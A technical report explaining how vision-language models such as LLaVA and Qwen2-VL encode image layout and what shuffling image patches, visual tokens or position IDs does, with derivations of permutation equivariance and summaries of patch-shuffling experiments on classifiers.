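# Where a visual token permutation is applied: before the vision encoder, after the projector, or to position IDs

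## How an image becomes an ordered sequence of tokens

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text and produces text, such as an answer to a question about the image. Common open designs join a vision encoder, which turns the image into a list of vectors, to a language model, which processes those vectors as though they were words. A visual token permutation deliberately scrambles that list, the image pieces it was made from, or the position numbers assigned to its vectors. The experimenter then asks the model the same questions as before and measures how the answers change.

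Researchers shuffle image tokens because a correct answer alone does not show whether the model used the image's layout or only local details, regardless of their arrangement. For example, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models*, reasoned that a model biased towards one order of its image tokens would lose a lot of accuracy if those tokens were shuffled.

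The inference works only if shuffling the tokens removes the image's layout. This is hard to do because spatial information is present at several stages between the pixels and the answer.

### From pixels to 576 tokens

LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant) is a useful example because the connection between its two networks is simple. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) used a single learned matrix to connect CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, to Vicuna, an open chat model. For the next version, LLaVA-1.5, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, enlarged the input to 336 by 336 pixels and replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network. The encoder's full name is CLIP ViT-L/14@336px (*Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2024), which means that it is a large vision transformer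 (ViT) with patches 14 pixels on a side and images 336 pixels on a side.

A vision transformer, the design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced, begins by cutting the image into equal squares. Each square is a patch. For an image of height $H$ and width $W$ and a patch side of $P$, the number of patches is

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2} = \frac{336 \times 336}{14 \times 14} = 576,$$

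which is a grid of 24 rows and 24 columns.

Each patch has 14 × 14 pixels in three colours, or 588 numbers. The encoder flattens these into a vector and multiplies it by a learned matrix to produce a patch embedding of 1,024 numbers. Every patch is multiplied by the same matrix, so at this point the embedding depends only on the patch's pixels, and two identical patches have identical embeddings wherever they are in the image. The encoder also adds a class token to the front of the sequence, an extra vector that classifiers use as a summary of the whole image, but LLaVA does not pass it on.

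The patch embeddings then go through the encoder's layers, each of which mixes information across the vectors. LLaVA-1.5's encoder has 24 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). The encoder outputs 576 vectors, still one per patch and each still 1,024 numbers long.

The projector, a small network, then maps the encoder's outputs into the language model's word embedding space. In the LLaVA-1.5 configuration that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes, it turns a 576 × 1,024 array into a 576 × 5,120 array, where 5,120 is the width of the language model and varies with its size. LLaVA's projector processes each vector separately, so it doesn't mix information between patches, although projectors in some other models merge neighbouring patches. Each output vector is a visual token, which the language model treats much like a word embedding.

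A language model takes a sequence of tokens, so the grid of patches has to be flattened. The usual convention is to number the patches row by row from the top left, in the order you would read a page of English. If rows $r$ and columns $c$ both count from 0, the patch at $(r, c)$ becomes number $24r + c$. The patch in row 10, column 7 is number 247. The patch to its right is 248, but the one directly below it is 271, which is 24 places later. Patches 263 and 264 are consecutive in the sequence even though they are at opposite edges of the image, at the right end of row 10 and the left end of row 11.

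These 576 tokens normally go before the user's question, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes LLaVA's projector as producing prefix tokens. A short system message comes before them and shifts them all by the same number of places. When training the original LLaVA, however, Liu and colleagues randomly put the image before or after the first question. A token's slot is its place in the finished sequence.

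### All-to-all attention and causal attention

Both networks are transformers, which move information between tokens by attention. In each layer, every token produces three vectors, a query $\mathbf{q}$, a key $\mathbf{k}$ and a value. The score between token $i$ and token $j$ is the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key, divided by a constant. A softmax turns the scores for token $i$ into weights that add up to one, and token $i$ receives the weighted average of the values.

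This arithmetic doesn't depend on a token's position in the list. Without a separate position signal, shuffling the inputs produces the same outputs in the shuffled order, a property called permutation equivariance. A transformer therefore needs position information from another source, and the encoder and the language model get it in different ways.

Attention in the encoder is all-to-all, so each of the 576 patches can attend to every patch, including itself. Excluding the class token, that makes 331,776 pairs per layer. After several layers, the vector that began as patch 247 still corresponds to one square of the grid but contains information from across the image, which makes it a contextualised embedding.

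The language model uses a causal mask, so each token attends only to itself and to tokens in earlier slots. The mask sets all other attention scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Language models use a causal mask because they generate text one token at a time, and their predictions must not depend on words that do not exist yet. In a flattened image, token 247 can attend to the ten complete rows above it and to the first eight tokens of its own row, including itself, but to nothing further right or below. The top left token can attend to no other part of the image, while the bottom right token can attend to all of it. The mask leaves 166,176 of the encoder's 331,776 token pairs.

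When the image comes first, the mask also prevents visual tokens from attending to the text after them, so the language model processes the image the same way whatever the user asks. The question's tokens can attend to all 576 visual tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the language model does this processing over 32 layers, after the 24 layers of the encoder.

### Learned vectors and rotations

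The encoder position code comes in two kinds. CLIP's encoder, and so LLaVA's, uses the older one, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues chose for the first vision transformer. The encoder keeps a table with one learned vector for each place in the list and adds the right one to each patch embedding before the first layer:

$$\mathbf{z}_i = \mathbf{x}_i\mathbf{E} + \mathbf{e}_i .$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the patch as a string of pixel values, $\mathbf{E}$ is the patch-embedding matrix and $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the learned vector for place $i$. The two squares of blue sky now differ because their position vectors differ. The table of position vectors is one-dimensional. It has entries for places 247 and 271, but at the start of training it contains no information that one lies below the other. The network has to learn all such relations from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried position vectors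 with two-dimensional structure and saw no significant gain.

When images vary in size, a table of fixed length has no entries for the extra places in a larger grid. This is one reason newer encoders often use the second kind of code, which comes from language models. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed rotary position embedding, or RoPE, in *RoFormer*. Rather than adding anything to the token, RoPE rotates the query and the key by an angle that depends on a number, the position ID, just before their dot product is computed.

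RoPE groups the $d$ numbers of a query into pairs and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. For position ID $m$, it turns the arrow of pair $j$ by the angle $m\theta_j$, which moves the arrow's tip from $(x, y)$ to $(x', y')$:

$$x' = x\cos(m\theta_j) - y\sin(m\theta_j), \qquad y' = y\cos(m\theta_j) + x\sin(m\theta_j).$$

Here $\theta_j = 10000^{-2j/d}$, and $j$ runs from 0 to $\tfrac{d}{2}-1$.

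The first pair rotates by one radian per step and the last by roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian. The fast pairs distinguish nearby positions, while the slow pairs change noticeably only over long distances.

Why rotate? Suppose that, within one pair, the query's arrow points at angle $\alpha$ and the key's at angle $\beta$. The dot product of two arrows depends on their lengths and on the angle between them. With the query at position $m$ and the key at position $n$, that angle becomes

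$$(\beta + n\theta_j) - (\alpha + m\theta_j) = (\beta - \alpha) + (n - m)\theta_j .$$

The separate values of $m$ and $n$ have gone, and only their difference is left. Write $R_m$ for the rotation of all pairs together, and the same fact takes the form in which Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sequential Distance*, state it:

$$(R_m\mathbf{q})^\top (R_n\mathbf{k}) = \mathbf{q}^\top R_{n-m}\,\mathbf{k}.$$

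Adding the same constant to every position ID therefore does not change any attention score, and a system message before the image does not change the relative positions of the visual tokens.

RoPE in an image encoder gives each patch two numbers, its column and its row. The query is split into halves, and the column number rotates one half while the row number rotates the other. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) writes this out for a query of four numbers, where the first two turn by $m_1\theta$ and the last two by $m_2\theta$. The score is then the sum of a part that depends on the horizontal offset and a part that depends on the vertical offset, as the derivation in EleutherAI's *rotary embeddings* shows. In *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer*, Heo, Park and colleagues (2024) lower RoPE's constant from 10,000 to 100 for images because each index covers a much shorter range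 (0 to 23 in the example, instead of 0 to 575). They also note that this scheme cannot directly represent diagonal directions, and propose a variant with learned frequencies that mixes the two axes.

The model adds a learned position vector to each patch embedding once, before the first layer, and later layers carry this position information forward with the patch's content. A rotation instead applies in every layer, to the queries and keys only. It leaves the values unchanged, so it influences a patch embedding by changing how much each patch contributes to it.

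### Position IDs in the language model

Vicuna uses plain RoPE, with one position ID per token, and by default the ID is the slot number. LLaVA's language model therefore represents positions in a two-dimensional image with a one-dimensional sequence of IDs. The ID of patch 247 differs by 1 from that of the patch to its right and by 24 from that of the patch below it. Su and colleagues state that under RoPE the dependency between tokens decays with distance, which would put vertical neighbours at a disadvantage. However, the mathematical result behind this is an upper limit on the attention score, so a particular query and key can still match well at a distance of 24.

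Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2-VL*, replaced the single ruler with three. Their multimodal rotary position embedding, M-RoPE, gives every token a tuple $\mathbf{p} = (t, h, w)$ for time, height and width. It divides the query and the key into three chunks, and each ID rotates its own chunk:

$$\left(R_t\,\mathbf{q}^{(t)},\; R_h\,\mathbf{q}^{(h)},\; R_w\,\mathbf{q}^{(w)}\right).$$

For a text token, the time, $h$ and $w$ IDs are equal, so M-RoPE works the same as ordinary RoPE. The tokens of a still image share one time ID, while $h$ and $w$ follow the row and the column. In a video, the time ID goes up by one with each frame. The tokens after the image start at the highest ID so far plus one.

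Suppose ten text tokens, with IDs 0 to 9, precede a 24 by 24 grid of visual tokens. Under M-RoPE, every visual token has $t = 10$, and both $h$ and $w$ run from 10 to 33. The patch in row 10, column 7 has the tuple (10, 20, 17). The question after the image begins at (34, 34, 34), whereas under plain RoPE it would begin at 586.

The score again depends only on differences, now one for each axis. For two patches $a$ and $b$ of the same image, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models*, write the offset as

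$$\mathbf{p}_b - \mathbf{p}_a = (0,\; h_b - h_a,\; w_b - w_a).$$

The neighbour on the right is at offset (0, 0, 1) and the neighbour below is at (0, 1, 0), so the penalty on vertical neighbours disappears. They also note that, as a side effect, the rotation between a word and a patch depends on where the patch is, because text tokens have height and width IDs too, even though a word has no position in the picture. The offset from the first word of the question to the patch in row 10, column 7 is (−24, −14, −17), and every other patch has a different offset.

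Later models keep the three IDs but distribute them differently over the query. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes interleaving the axes across the dimensions, so that each has both fast and slow pairs, where the original chunks gave each axis its own band of frequencies. (The same report glosses $h$ as horizontal and $w$ as vertical, against height and width in Qwen2-VL, so it pays to check which axis an ID counts before editing it.)

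M-RoPE does not change the causal mask. The visual tokens still form one sequence, row by row, and the mask still depends on each token's index in that sequence.

### Four carriers of spatial information

A model of this type holds the layout of an image in four places.

Reordering whole patches doesn't change the arrangement of pixels within each patch, which goes into the patch embedding. A patch of 14 by 14 pixels spans about four per cent of the picture's width, enough for a corner, a bit of texture or perhaps a very small digit.

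The encoder position code marks each patch's place in the grid during all-to-all attention. It affects which patches contribute to which embeddings, and if it uses learned vectors, it is part of the sum that enters the first layer. The code is applied before the visual tokens reach the language model.

A token's slot in the sequence acts only through the causal mask, by determining which tokens that token can attend to. Slot order is a coarse signal because it separates earlier tokens from later ones but contains no distances.

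The position ID determines the distances between tokens through the rotation of queries and keys. A token's slot and its position ID enter the attention computation at different points, and software can change either one without the other. This distinction is easy to overlook in LLaVA because both come from the same count and are normally equal. With M-RoPE, they differ visibly even in an unmodified model. Tokens 263 and 264 occupy adjacent slots, but their width IDs are 23 apart.

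## What each permutation changes and what it leaves in place

An experimenter can scramble the encoder position code, the slots or the position IDs, alone or in combination. "Shuffling the image tokens" could therefore mean at least three different experiments, so each operation must be defined by what it moves and what it leaves in place. Five operations cover the tests in the rest of the report.

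### Five operations

Two operations rearrange the patches before the encoder. In a pre-encoder shuffle, the encoder receives the rearranged patches as an ordinary picture. Its position codes stay fixed to the grid, so a patch that moves from the top left corner to the bottom right gets the bottom right code. In a patch-and-code move, each patch keeps its code when it moves to a new place in the list. This operation tests nothing new by itself, as derived below, but it helps relate the other operations to one another.

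The other three act on the visual tokens after the projector. A post-projector shuffle moves the tokens to new slots, and each slot keeps its position ID. An ID-only edit leaves every token in its slot and reassigns the position IDs. An order-only edit also moves the tokens to new slots, but each token keeps its own ID. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the ID-only and order-only edits separately, and then both together in a condition they call order-and-id.

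All five operations only rearrange existing elements, so the number of tokens and the range of position IDs stay the same. The text after the image therefore keeps its position IDs, as Cui and colleagues note for their own edits.

The pixels inside each patch also stay the same, as long as the cuts fall on patch boundaries. *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) ensured this by shuffling pieces whose side was a multiple of the encoder's patch size. Shuffling 20-pixel pieces in a model with 14-pixel patches would also scramble the patches' contents, and you couldn't tell how much of the damage came from that.

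### Permutation equivariance of the encoder

Let $X$ be the matrix of patch embeddings, $E$ the matrix of position codes, and $f(X, E)$ the encoder's output, each with one row per patch. A permutation matrix $P$ has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, so $PX$ contains the rows of $X$ in a new order. Its inverse $P^{-1}$, which equals its transpose $P^\top$, restores the original order.

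A pre-encoder shuffle is then $f(PX, E)$, and a patch-and-code move is $f(PX, PE)$. For a plain vision transformer,

$$f(PX, PE) = P f(X, E).$$

If the patches are reordered and each keeps its code, the encoder produces the same embeddings in the new order. This is permutation equivariance, applied to patches and codes together. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, proved it for a simplified transformer block without layer normalisation. The attention step below follows the proof in *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026).

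An encoder with learned position vectors adds those vectors, $E$, to the patch embeddings, $X$, so its first layer receives $Z = X + E$. If a permutation $P$ moves each patch together with its position vector, the layer receives $PX + PE = P(X + E) = PZ$, which is $Z$ with its rows reordered.

Attention computes queries $Q = ZW_Q$, keys $K = ZW_K$ and values $V = ZW_V$. The weight matrices multiply from the right and $P$ multiplies from the left, so the reordered input gives $PQ$, $PK$ and $PV$. The table of scores becomes

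$$(PQ)(PK)^\top = P\,QK^\top P^\top,$$

which has the same numbers as before, with its rows and columns rearranged in the same way. The softmax handles each row separately, and the order of the numbers within a row doesn't affect the weight that each one gets. If $A$ is the original table of weights, the new table is $PAP^\top$. Multiplying by the values gives

$$PAP^\top PV = PAV,$$

because $P^\top P$ is the identity matrix. The attention output is the old output in the new order.

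The rest of a layer consists of normalisation, a feed-forward network and residual additions, all of which process one row at a time. *An Image Is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches* (Nguyen, Assran and colleagues, 2024) describes most transformer operations as either global, like attention, or confined to a single token. An operation confined to a single token gives the same result wherever the token is in the list. A whole layer therefore turns $PZ$ into $P$ times its output for $Z$. That output is the next layer's input, so the same argument applies through all the layers. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) uses this induction for a network without position codes, and *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications* (2023) checks each operator separately.

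With a rotary code, the score between two patches depends on their contents and position codes. If each patch keeps its code when the patches are reordered, the score table again has the same numbers in rearranged rows and columns, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) covers both kinds of code by treating each token as a pair of a feature and a position, and the input to attention as a set of these pairs. A set has no order, so listing the pairs in a different order can't change the result.

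The formula does not apply when the patches move and the codes stay. Nguyen and colleagues call their transformer on single pixels permutation equivariant, although it learns a position embedding for each pixel. That is correct only if the embeddings move with the pixels. When the codes stay in place, the output can depend heavily on patch order. Yun and colleagues prove that a transformer with trainable position codes can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function on a bounded range of inputs, including functions that depend on order in this way.

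### A pre-encoder shuffle is a reassignment of codes

Since $P P^{-1}$ is the identity, $E$ is the same as $P(P^{-1}E)$. Putting this into a pre-encoder shuffle and applying equivariance gives

$$f(PX, E) = f\big(PX,\, P(P^{-1}E)\big) = P f(X, P^{-1}E).$$

On the right-hand side, the encoder processes the patches in their original order with reassigned position codes, and then its outputs are reordered. Shuffling the patches before the encoder therefore gives the same result as making these two changes.

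Qin and colleagues also write in a footnote that patch shuffling "is equivalent to shuffling the position embeddings". Their models are image classifiers, which use only the class token's output. The class token stays at the front during the shuffle, so reordering the other outputs does not affect the classification. In a vision-language model, the order of the outputs determines which slot each one fills, so the $P$ in front has to stay.

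The inverse is easy to get wrong when implementing this. Suppose three patches A, B, C have codes $e_0, e_1, e_2$, and the shuffle puts them in the order B, C, A. Then B receives $e_0$, C receives $e_1$ and A receives $e_2$. In the original patch order the codes are $(e_2, e_0, e_1)$, which is $P^{-1}E$. Applying the shuffle itself to the codes would instead give $(e_1, e_2, e_0)$. A mirror or a swap is its own inverse, so both give the same result. The inverse of a uniformly random shuffle is also uniformly random, so averages over many shuffles agree, but the results for a single image may differ.

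An experimenter can also reassign the codes without the reordering. The encoder then computes the same embeddings as for the rearranged picture, but they enter the language model in the original slots. Cui and colleagues do this with mirrored codes and describe the edit as close to moving every patch to its mirrored cell. Unlike a true mirror image, the edit does not mirror the pixels inside each patch, the slots in the language model or, in encoders that have them, the attention windows and the order in which neighbouring patches merge.

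### Moving visual tokens is the same as moving patches with their codes

Write $h$ for the projector. If it processes each vector separately, as LLaVA's does, then reordering its inputs only reorders its outputs, and $h(PF) = P h(F)$ for any encoder output $F$. A patch-and-code move therefore delivers

$$h\big(f(PX, PE)\big) = P\,h\big(f(X, E)\big)$$

to the language model. The right-hand side is a post-projector shuffle. The two operations are identical, even though one happens before the encoder and the other after the projector.

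This identity is why a post-projector shuffle needs careful interpretation. Shuffling the tokens after the projector is equivalent to scrambling the patches without changing any embedding. The encoder has already processed every patch with its original position code and neighbours, so each embedding keeps whatever information the encoder added about the patch's surroundings.

By the formula in the previous part, a pre-encoder shuffle is a reassignment of encoder codes followed by a post-projector shuffle. It therefore changes everything a post-projector shuffle changes, plus the encoder's computation, but it need not reduce accuracy more. After a pre-encoder shuffle, the encoder code, slots and position IDs all match the scrambled picture. After a post-projector shuffle, the embeddings still reflect the original layout, while the slots and position IDs match the new one. This conflict could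 cause some of the damage from a post-projector shuffle, even if the model made little use of the token order itself.

### A post-projector shuffle is an order-only edit followed by an ID-only edit

The language model's side needs two more symbols. Let $T$ be the list of visual tokens in slot order and $D$ the list of their position IDs, also in slot order. With the question held fixed, let $g(T, D)$ be the model's text output. The operations are then

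- post-projector shuffle: $g(PT, D)$
- ID-only edit: $g(T, PD)$
- order-only edit: $g(PT, PD)$

An order-only edit turns $(T, D)$ into $(PT, PD)$. An ID-only edit with the inverse permutation then puts the IDs back in their old order and leaves the tokens in their new slots, which gives $(PT, D)$. So a post-projector shuffle is an order-only edit followed by an ID-only edit. For a mirror, the order-and-id condition of Cui and colleagues is a post-projector shuffle with a regular permutation instead of a random one.

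An order-only edit changes only which tokens the causal mask allows each token to attend to. Each token keeps its position ID, so the rotation between any two tokens stays the same. An ID-only edit changes these rotations but not which pairs of tokens the mask allows.

The permutation determines how much of the causal order an order-only edit disturbs. A 24 by 24 grid has 165,600 pairs of tokens, and the causal mask lets only the later token in each pair attend to the earlier one. A left-right mirror of the token order reverses this direction only for pairs in the same row, which make up 6,624 pairs, or 4 per cent. An up-down mirror reverses the other 96 per cent, and a random shuffle reverses half of all pairs on average.

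Order-only and ID-only edits also break the usual match between slot and ID. In an unedited model with plain RoPE, a token never attends to a token with a higher ID than its own. After either edit it often does, and the resulting rotation has the opposite sign to any in the language model's training. With M-RoPE, both signs already occur along the width, since a token normally attends to tokens above it and further right, but the reversed sign along the height would be new. A post-projector shuffle avoids the problem because it keeps slots and IDs matched. A loss of accuracy after one of the other edits may partly reflect unfamiliar rotations.

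### When an order-only edit has no effect

Suppose that the language model let image tokens attend to one another in both directions, while text remained causal. An order-only edit would then leave the text output exactly as it was:

$$g(PT, PD) = g(T, D).$$

Text before the image can't attend to the image, so it doesn't change. Each image token attends to that text and to all the image tokens, and the attention scores depend on the tokens' contents and position IDs, which have moved together. As in the encoder, the image tokens therefore come out of the layer as the same vectors in a new order. Each question token then takes a weighted sum over all the image tokens, and the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum. The same holds in every later layer. *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (2024) states more generally that a transformer without causal attention makes the same next-token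 prediction however the earlier tokens are permuted.

Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, give an example in text. To stop a language model's answers from depending on the order of the options in a multiple-choice question, they replaced the causal mask with two-way attention across the prompt and gave corresponding words in parallel statements the same position ID. In their example, *great* and *awful* swap places between two such statements, which changes the stated preference from Paris to London. The IDs do not change, so this is an order-only edit, and the model would give the same next-token probabilities for both prompts. Egressy and Stühmer considered this a fault and added another mask to fix it.

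*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024) states the condition behind such results: a reordering leaves the output unchanged only if it affects neither the position encoding nor the attention mask. An order-only edit doesn't affect the position encoding, so whether the output changes depends on the mask. If the mask is two-way within the image, a post-projector shuffle is also equivalent to an ID-only edit, since $g(PT, D) = g(T, P^{-1}D)$.

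The equality fails for models with a causal mask, which include most of the models in this report. Tsai and colleagues prove this by noting that if the mask hides a token from a query, some permutation moves that token into the range the query can attend to, which changes the weighted sum. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) also notes that causal attention is not permutation equivariant, because the mask adds positional information.

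The effect on the answer is indirect, however. In the language model's first layer, the question's tokens attend to all the visual tokens, whose contents and IDs are unchanged, so the outputs for the question's tokens stay the same. The outputs for the visual tokens change, because each visual token now attends to a different subset of the others. The question's tokens attend to these altered visual tokens only from the second layer on. An order-only edit can therefore affect the answer only through information that visual tokens pass to one another inside the language model.

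There is evidence that transformers can use the order in a causal mask when they have to. Tsai and colleagues trained translation models without position codes in the decoder's self-attention, the part with the causal mask. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, fell only from 34.71 to 34.49. With no position codes anywhere in the model, it fell to 14.47. In next-word prediction, where the causal mask was the only other source of order, removing the codes raised perplexity from 24.28 to 30.92 (lower is better). The mask supplied some of the order, but explicit codes still helped. These models learned without the codes, whereas a vision-language model has position IDs throughout training and may rely on the mask much less.

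### A grid of four patches

Take an image with patches A and B in the top row and C and D below them. The patches have numbers 0 to 3 in reading order, and the position codes, slots and IDs have the same numbers. For simplicity, let the IDs be plain RoPE's single numbers. The permutation swaps the two columns, so the arrangement

$$\begin{matrix} A & B \\ C & D \end{matrix} \qquad \text{becomes} \qquad \begin{matrix} B & A \\ D & C \end{matrix}.$$

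The pixels inside each patch keep their orientation, so this isn't quite a mirror image. In the table, the four numbers in each group are for A, B, C and D, in that order.

| Operation | Encoder codes | Neighbours in the encoder | Slots | Position IDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0, 1, 2, 3 | B right of A, D right of C | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Pre-encoder shuffle | 1, 0, 3, 2 | B left of A, D left of C | 1, 0, 3, 2 | 1, 0, 3, 2 |
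| Patch-and-code move | 0, 1, 2, 3 | B right of A, D right of C | 1, 0, 3, 2 | 1, 0, 3, 2 |
| Post-projector shuffle | 0, 1, 2, 3 | B right of A, D right of C | 1, 0, 3, 2 | 1, 0, 3, 2 |
| ID-only edit | 0, 1, 2, 3 | B right of A, D right of C | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0, 3, 2 |
| Order-only edit | 0, 1, 2, 3 | B right of A, D right of C | 1, 0, 3, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

Only the pre-encoder shuffle changes the two encoder columns. After a post-projector shuffle, the token for A is in slot 1 with ID 1, like a top right patch, but the encoder computed its embedding with A at the top left and B on its right. The rows for the post-projector shuffle and the patch-and-code move are the same, as the identity requires.

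The order-only edit puts the tokens in the order B, A, D, C. Before the edit, B could attend to A, and D could attend to C. Now A can attend to B, and C can attend to D. The other four pairs keep their direction, because C and D still come after both A and B. The ID-only edit keeps all six directions but changes some of the distances between IDs. The IDs of A and D go from 3 apart to 1, those of B and C go from 1 apart to 3, and those of A and C stay 2 apart.

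### What the derivations assume

The encoder formulas hold only if every patch can attend to every other patch and only the position code distinguishes one place from another. If patches attend only within fixed windows, moving a patch may also put it in a different window, which reassigning its code doesn't reproduce. Moving patches together with their codes is equivalent to shuffling tokens after the projector only if the projector also processes each token separately. A projector that merges neighbours would combine different patches after the move. Several current models, covered in a later section, fail one or both conditions. Splitting a post-projector shuffle into an order-only edit and an ID-only edit requires neither condition, because both edits act on tokens the projector has already produced.

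The equalities also hold only in exact arithmetic. Computers round, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different sums. Egressy and Stühmer had to run their models at higher numerical precision to guarantee identical answers. At ordinary precision, an edit that should have no effect may still change an answer when two options are almost tied.

The identities can also help find mistakes in shuffling code. Before every run, Cui and colleagues check that their reimplementation of the position code matches the original when they mirror nothing. A stronger check is to run a patch-and-code move and a post-projector shuffle with the same permutation and compare the visual tokens. If the tokens differ by more than rounding error, either the code has a mistake or one of the assumptions doesn't hold for the model.

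## Shuffling image patches before the vision encoder

Shuffling patches before the encoder is the easiest of the five operations to run because it only edits the image. It works on any model that accepts images, including commercial models whose internals outsiders can't access. Researchers were already running it on image classifiers in 2021, and those experiments shaped how people now interpret its results on vision-language models.

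### Cutting and reassembling the picture

The experimenter resizes the image to the encoder's input size and divides it into a grid of cells, each of which may be larger than one of the encoder's patches. The experimenter then rearranges the cells using a random permutation and gives the model the shuffled image with the usual question. The answer key doesn't change.

The resizing has to happen before the image is cut into cells. If you cut a 448-pixel image into 14-pixel cells and the model then shrinks it to 336 pixels, the cells end up 10.5 pixels wide and no longer match the model's patches.

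The permutation can be new for every image or the same for all of them. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) uses one fixed order for a whole dataset and distinguishes two kinds of shuffle. Global shuffling, the kind relevant here, moves whole cells and keeps their contents. Local shuffling permutes the pixels inside each cell but leaves the cells in place, which damages texture and preserves the overall composition.

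### Damage to objects and context

A 24 by 24 grid of patches has 1,104 pairs that share an edge. After a random shuffle, on average fewer than two of those pairs are still next to each other in the same relative position. A laptop that spans a third of the image's width and height covers about 64 patches, and the shuffle scatters them across the whole image.

The shuffle also breaks the match between a patch's content and its position code. A patch of sky may get a code from the bottom row, where sky rarely appeared in training. The changed codes alter how much information each patch receives from the others. A brown patch that would have received information from a nearby ear and eye may now receive more from the carpet.

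Shuffling preserves everything inside a cell, including colour, fine texture and short edges, as well as the picture's overall mix of colours, since no cell is removed. That may be enough to recognise a brick wall or a dog's coat. Larger cells preserve more, and a 42-pixel cell could contain a small face.

### Image classifiers under shuffling

The classifier experiments use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) shuffled its validation images on grids of several sizes and tested DeiT, a family of vision transformers, against convolutional networks. DeiT divides each 224-pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid of 16-pixel patches. Shuffling reduced its accuracy less than that of the convolutional networks, though the paper reports the results as curves without a table of values. A version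 of DeiT without position codes still classified reasonably well, and its accuracy fell less under shuffling than the normal version's. Naseer and colleagues concluded that position codes give these classifiers only limited structural information.

They credit this tolerance to the transformer's ability to adjust its attention to the image's content. But another of their experiments suggests that it also depends on which visual cues the model learned to use. They trained DeiT on a version of ImageNet without local texture cues, so it had to rely on shape. Shuffling then hurt DeiT about as much as it hurt a convolutional network trained on the same images.

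Qin and colleagues viewed the same tolerance less favourably. Their vision transformers correctly classified shuffled images far more often than the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing, sometimes with high confidence where a person would struggle to name the object. To find out what the models were using, they trained ViT-B/16, a transformer with 16-pixel patches, entirely on shuffled images. It scored 79.1 per cent on ordinary ImageNet images, 5 points below the same model trained normally. On ImageNet-R, which has drawings, cartoons and other renditions of the same classes, the gap was 17 points. So the features that survive a shuffle are enough to classify photographs, but they transfer badly to pictures with different textures.

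Classifying photographs may hardly need the arrangement of patches. Nguyen and colleagues trained ViT-B with and without position embeddings, and it scored 82.8 per cent on ImageNet with learned embeddings and 81.2 without them. Patch order can't affect a classifier without position embeddings, so the 1.6-point difference roughly measures how much that order helps on this task, excluding any drop caused by showing a model unfamiliar images.

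The same study then swapped individual pixels before cutting the image into patches. Swapping 100 pairs lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, 10,000 pairs by 2.3 and 20,000 pairs by 5.3. Swapping 25,000 pairs, which is nearly every pixel in a 224×224 image, lowered it by 25.2 points. For the same number of swaps, swapping pixels that were farther apart lowered accuracy more.

Nguyen and colleagues used the same permutation for every image in both training and testing, so the network could adapt to it. The 25.2 points and the 1.6 are therefore not both results of shuffling a trained model. A fixed permutation of whole patches should not hurt a network trained this way, because it learns its position vectors from scratch and would learn them in a different order. The 25.2-point loss comes from breaking up the patches. Every patch passes through the same embedding matrix, and after the pixel swaps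 no single matrix suits them all. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

Some of the harm from a fixed permutation can come from later processing steps that disturb it. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* found that patch shuffling during pre-training hurt contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of one image. The suspected cause was random cropping after the shuffle, which shifts the scrambled cells differently each time. Shuffling after the cropping and other alterations instead restored much of the lost accuracy.

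### Cells that cut through the encoder's patches

Naseer and colleagues found that accuracy peaked when the shuffle grid matched the model's own 14 by 14 patch grid. They explain that a shuffle at this size moves patches without changing their contents. If layout were all that mattered, you would expect lower accuracy here than with coarser grids, because a finer grid destroys more of the layout.

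Misaligned cells also corrupt patch embeddings before any attention is applied. Where two cells meet inside a patch, the patch contains pieces of two unrelated parts of the picture, with a false straight edge between them. When the cells align with the patches, every seam falls between two patches, and each patch embedding is the same as in the original picture before the position vector is added.

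LLaVA-1.5 uses 336-pixel images and 14-pixel patches, so the cell side has to be a multiple of 14 pixels to avoid cutting through patches. An 8 by 8 grid works because each 42-pixel cell holds exactly three by three patches. A 14 by 14 grid, the natural choice for a model like DeiT, gives 24-pixel cells in LLaVA-1.5, and their edges cut through three quarters of the patches.

| Shuffle grid | Cell side in pixels | Patches with a seam inside | Neighbouring pairs kept within a cell |
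|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 84 | 0 of 576 | 960 of 1,104 |
| 8 by 8 | 42 | 0 of 576 | 768 of 1,104 |
| 12 by 12 | 28 | 0 of 576 | 576 of 1,104 |
| 14 by 14 | 24 | 432 of 576 | not comparable |
| 16 by 16 | 21 | 320 of 576 | not comparable |
| 24 by 24 | 14 | 0 of 576 | 0 of 1,104 |

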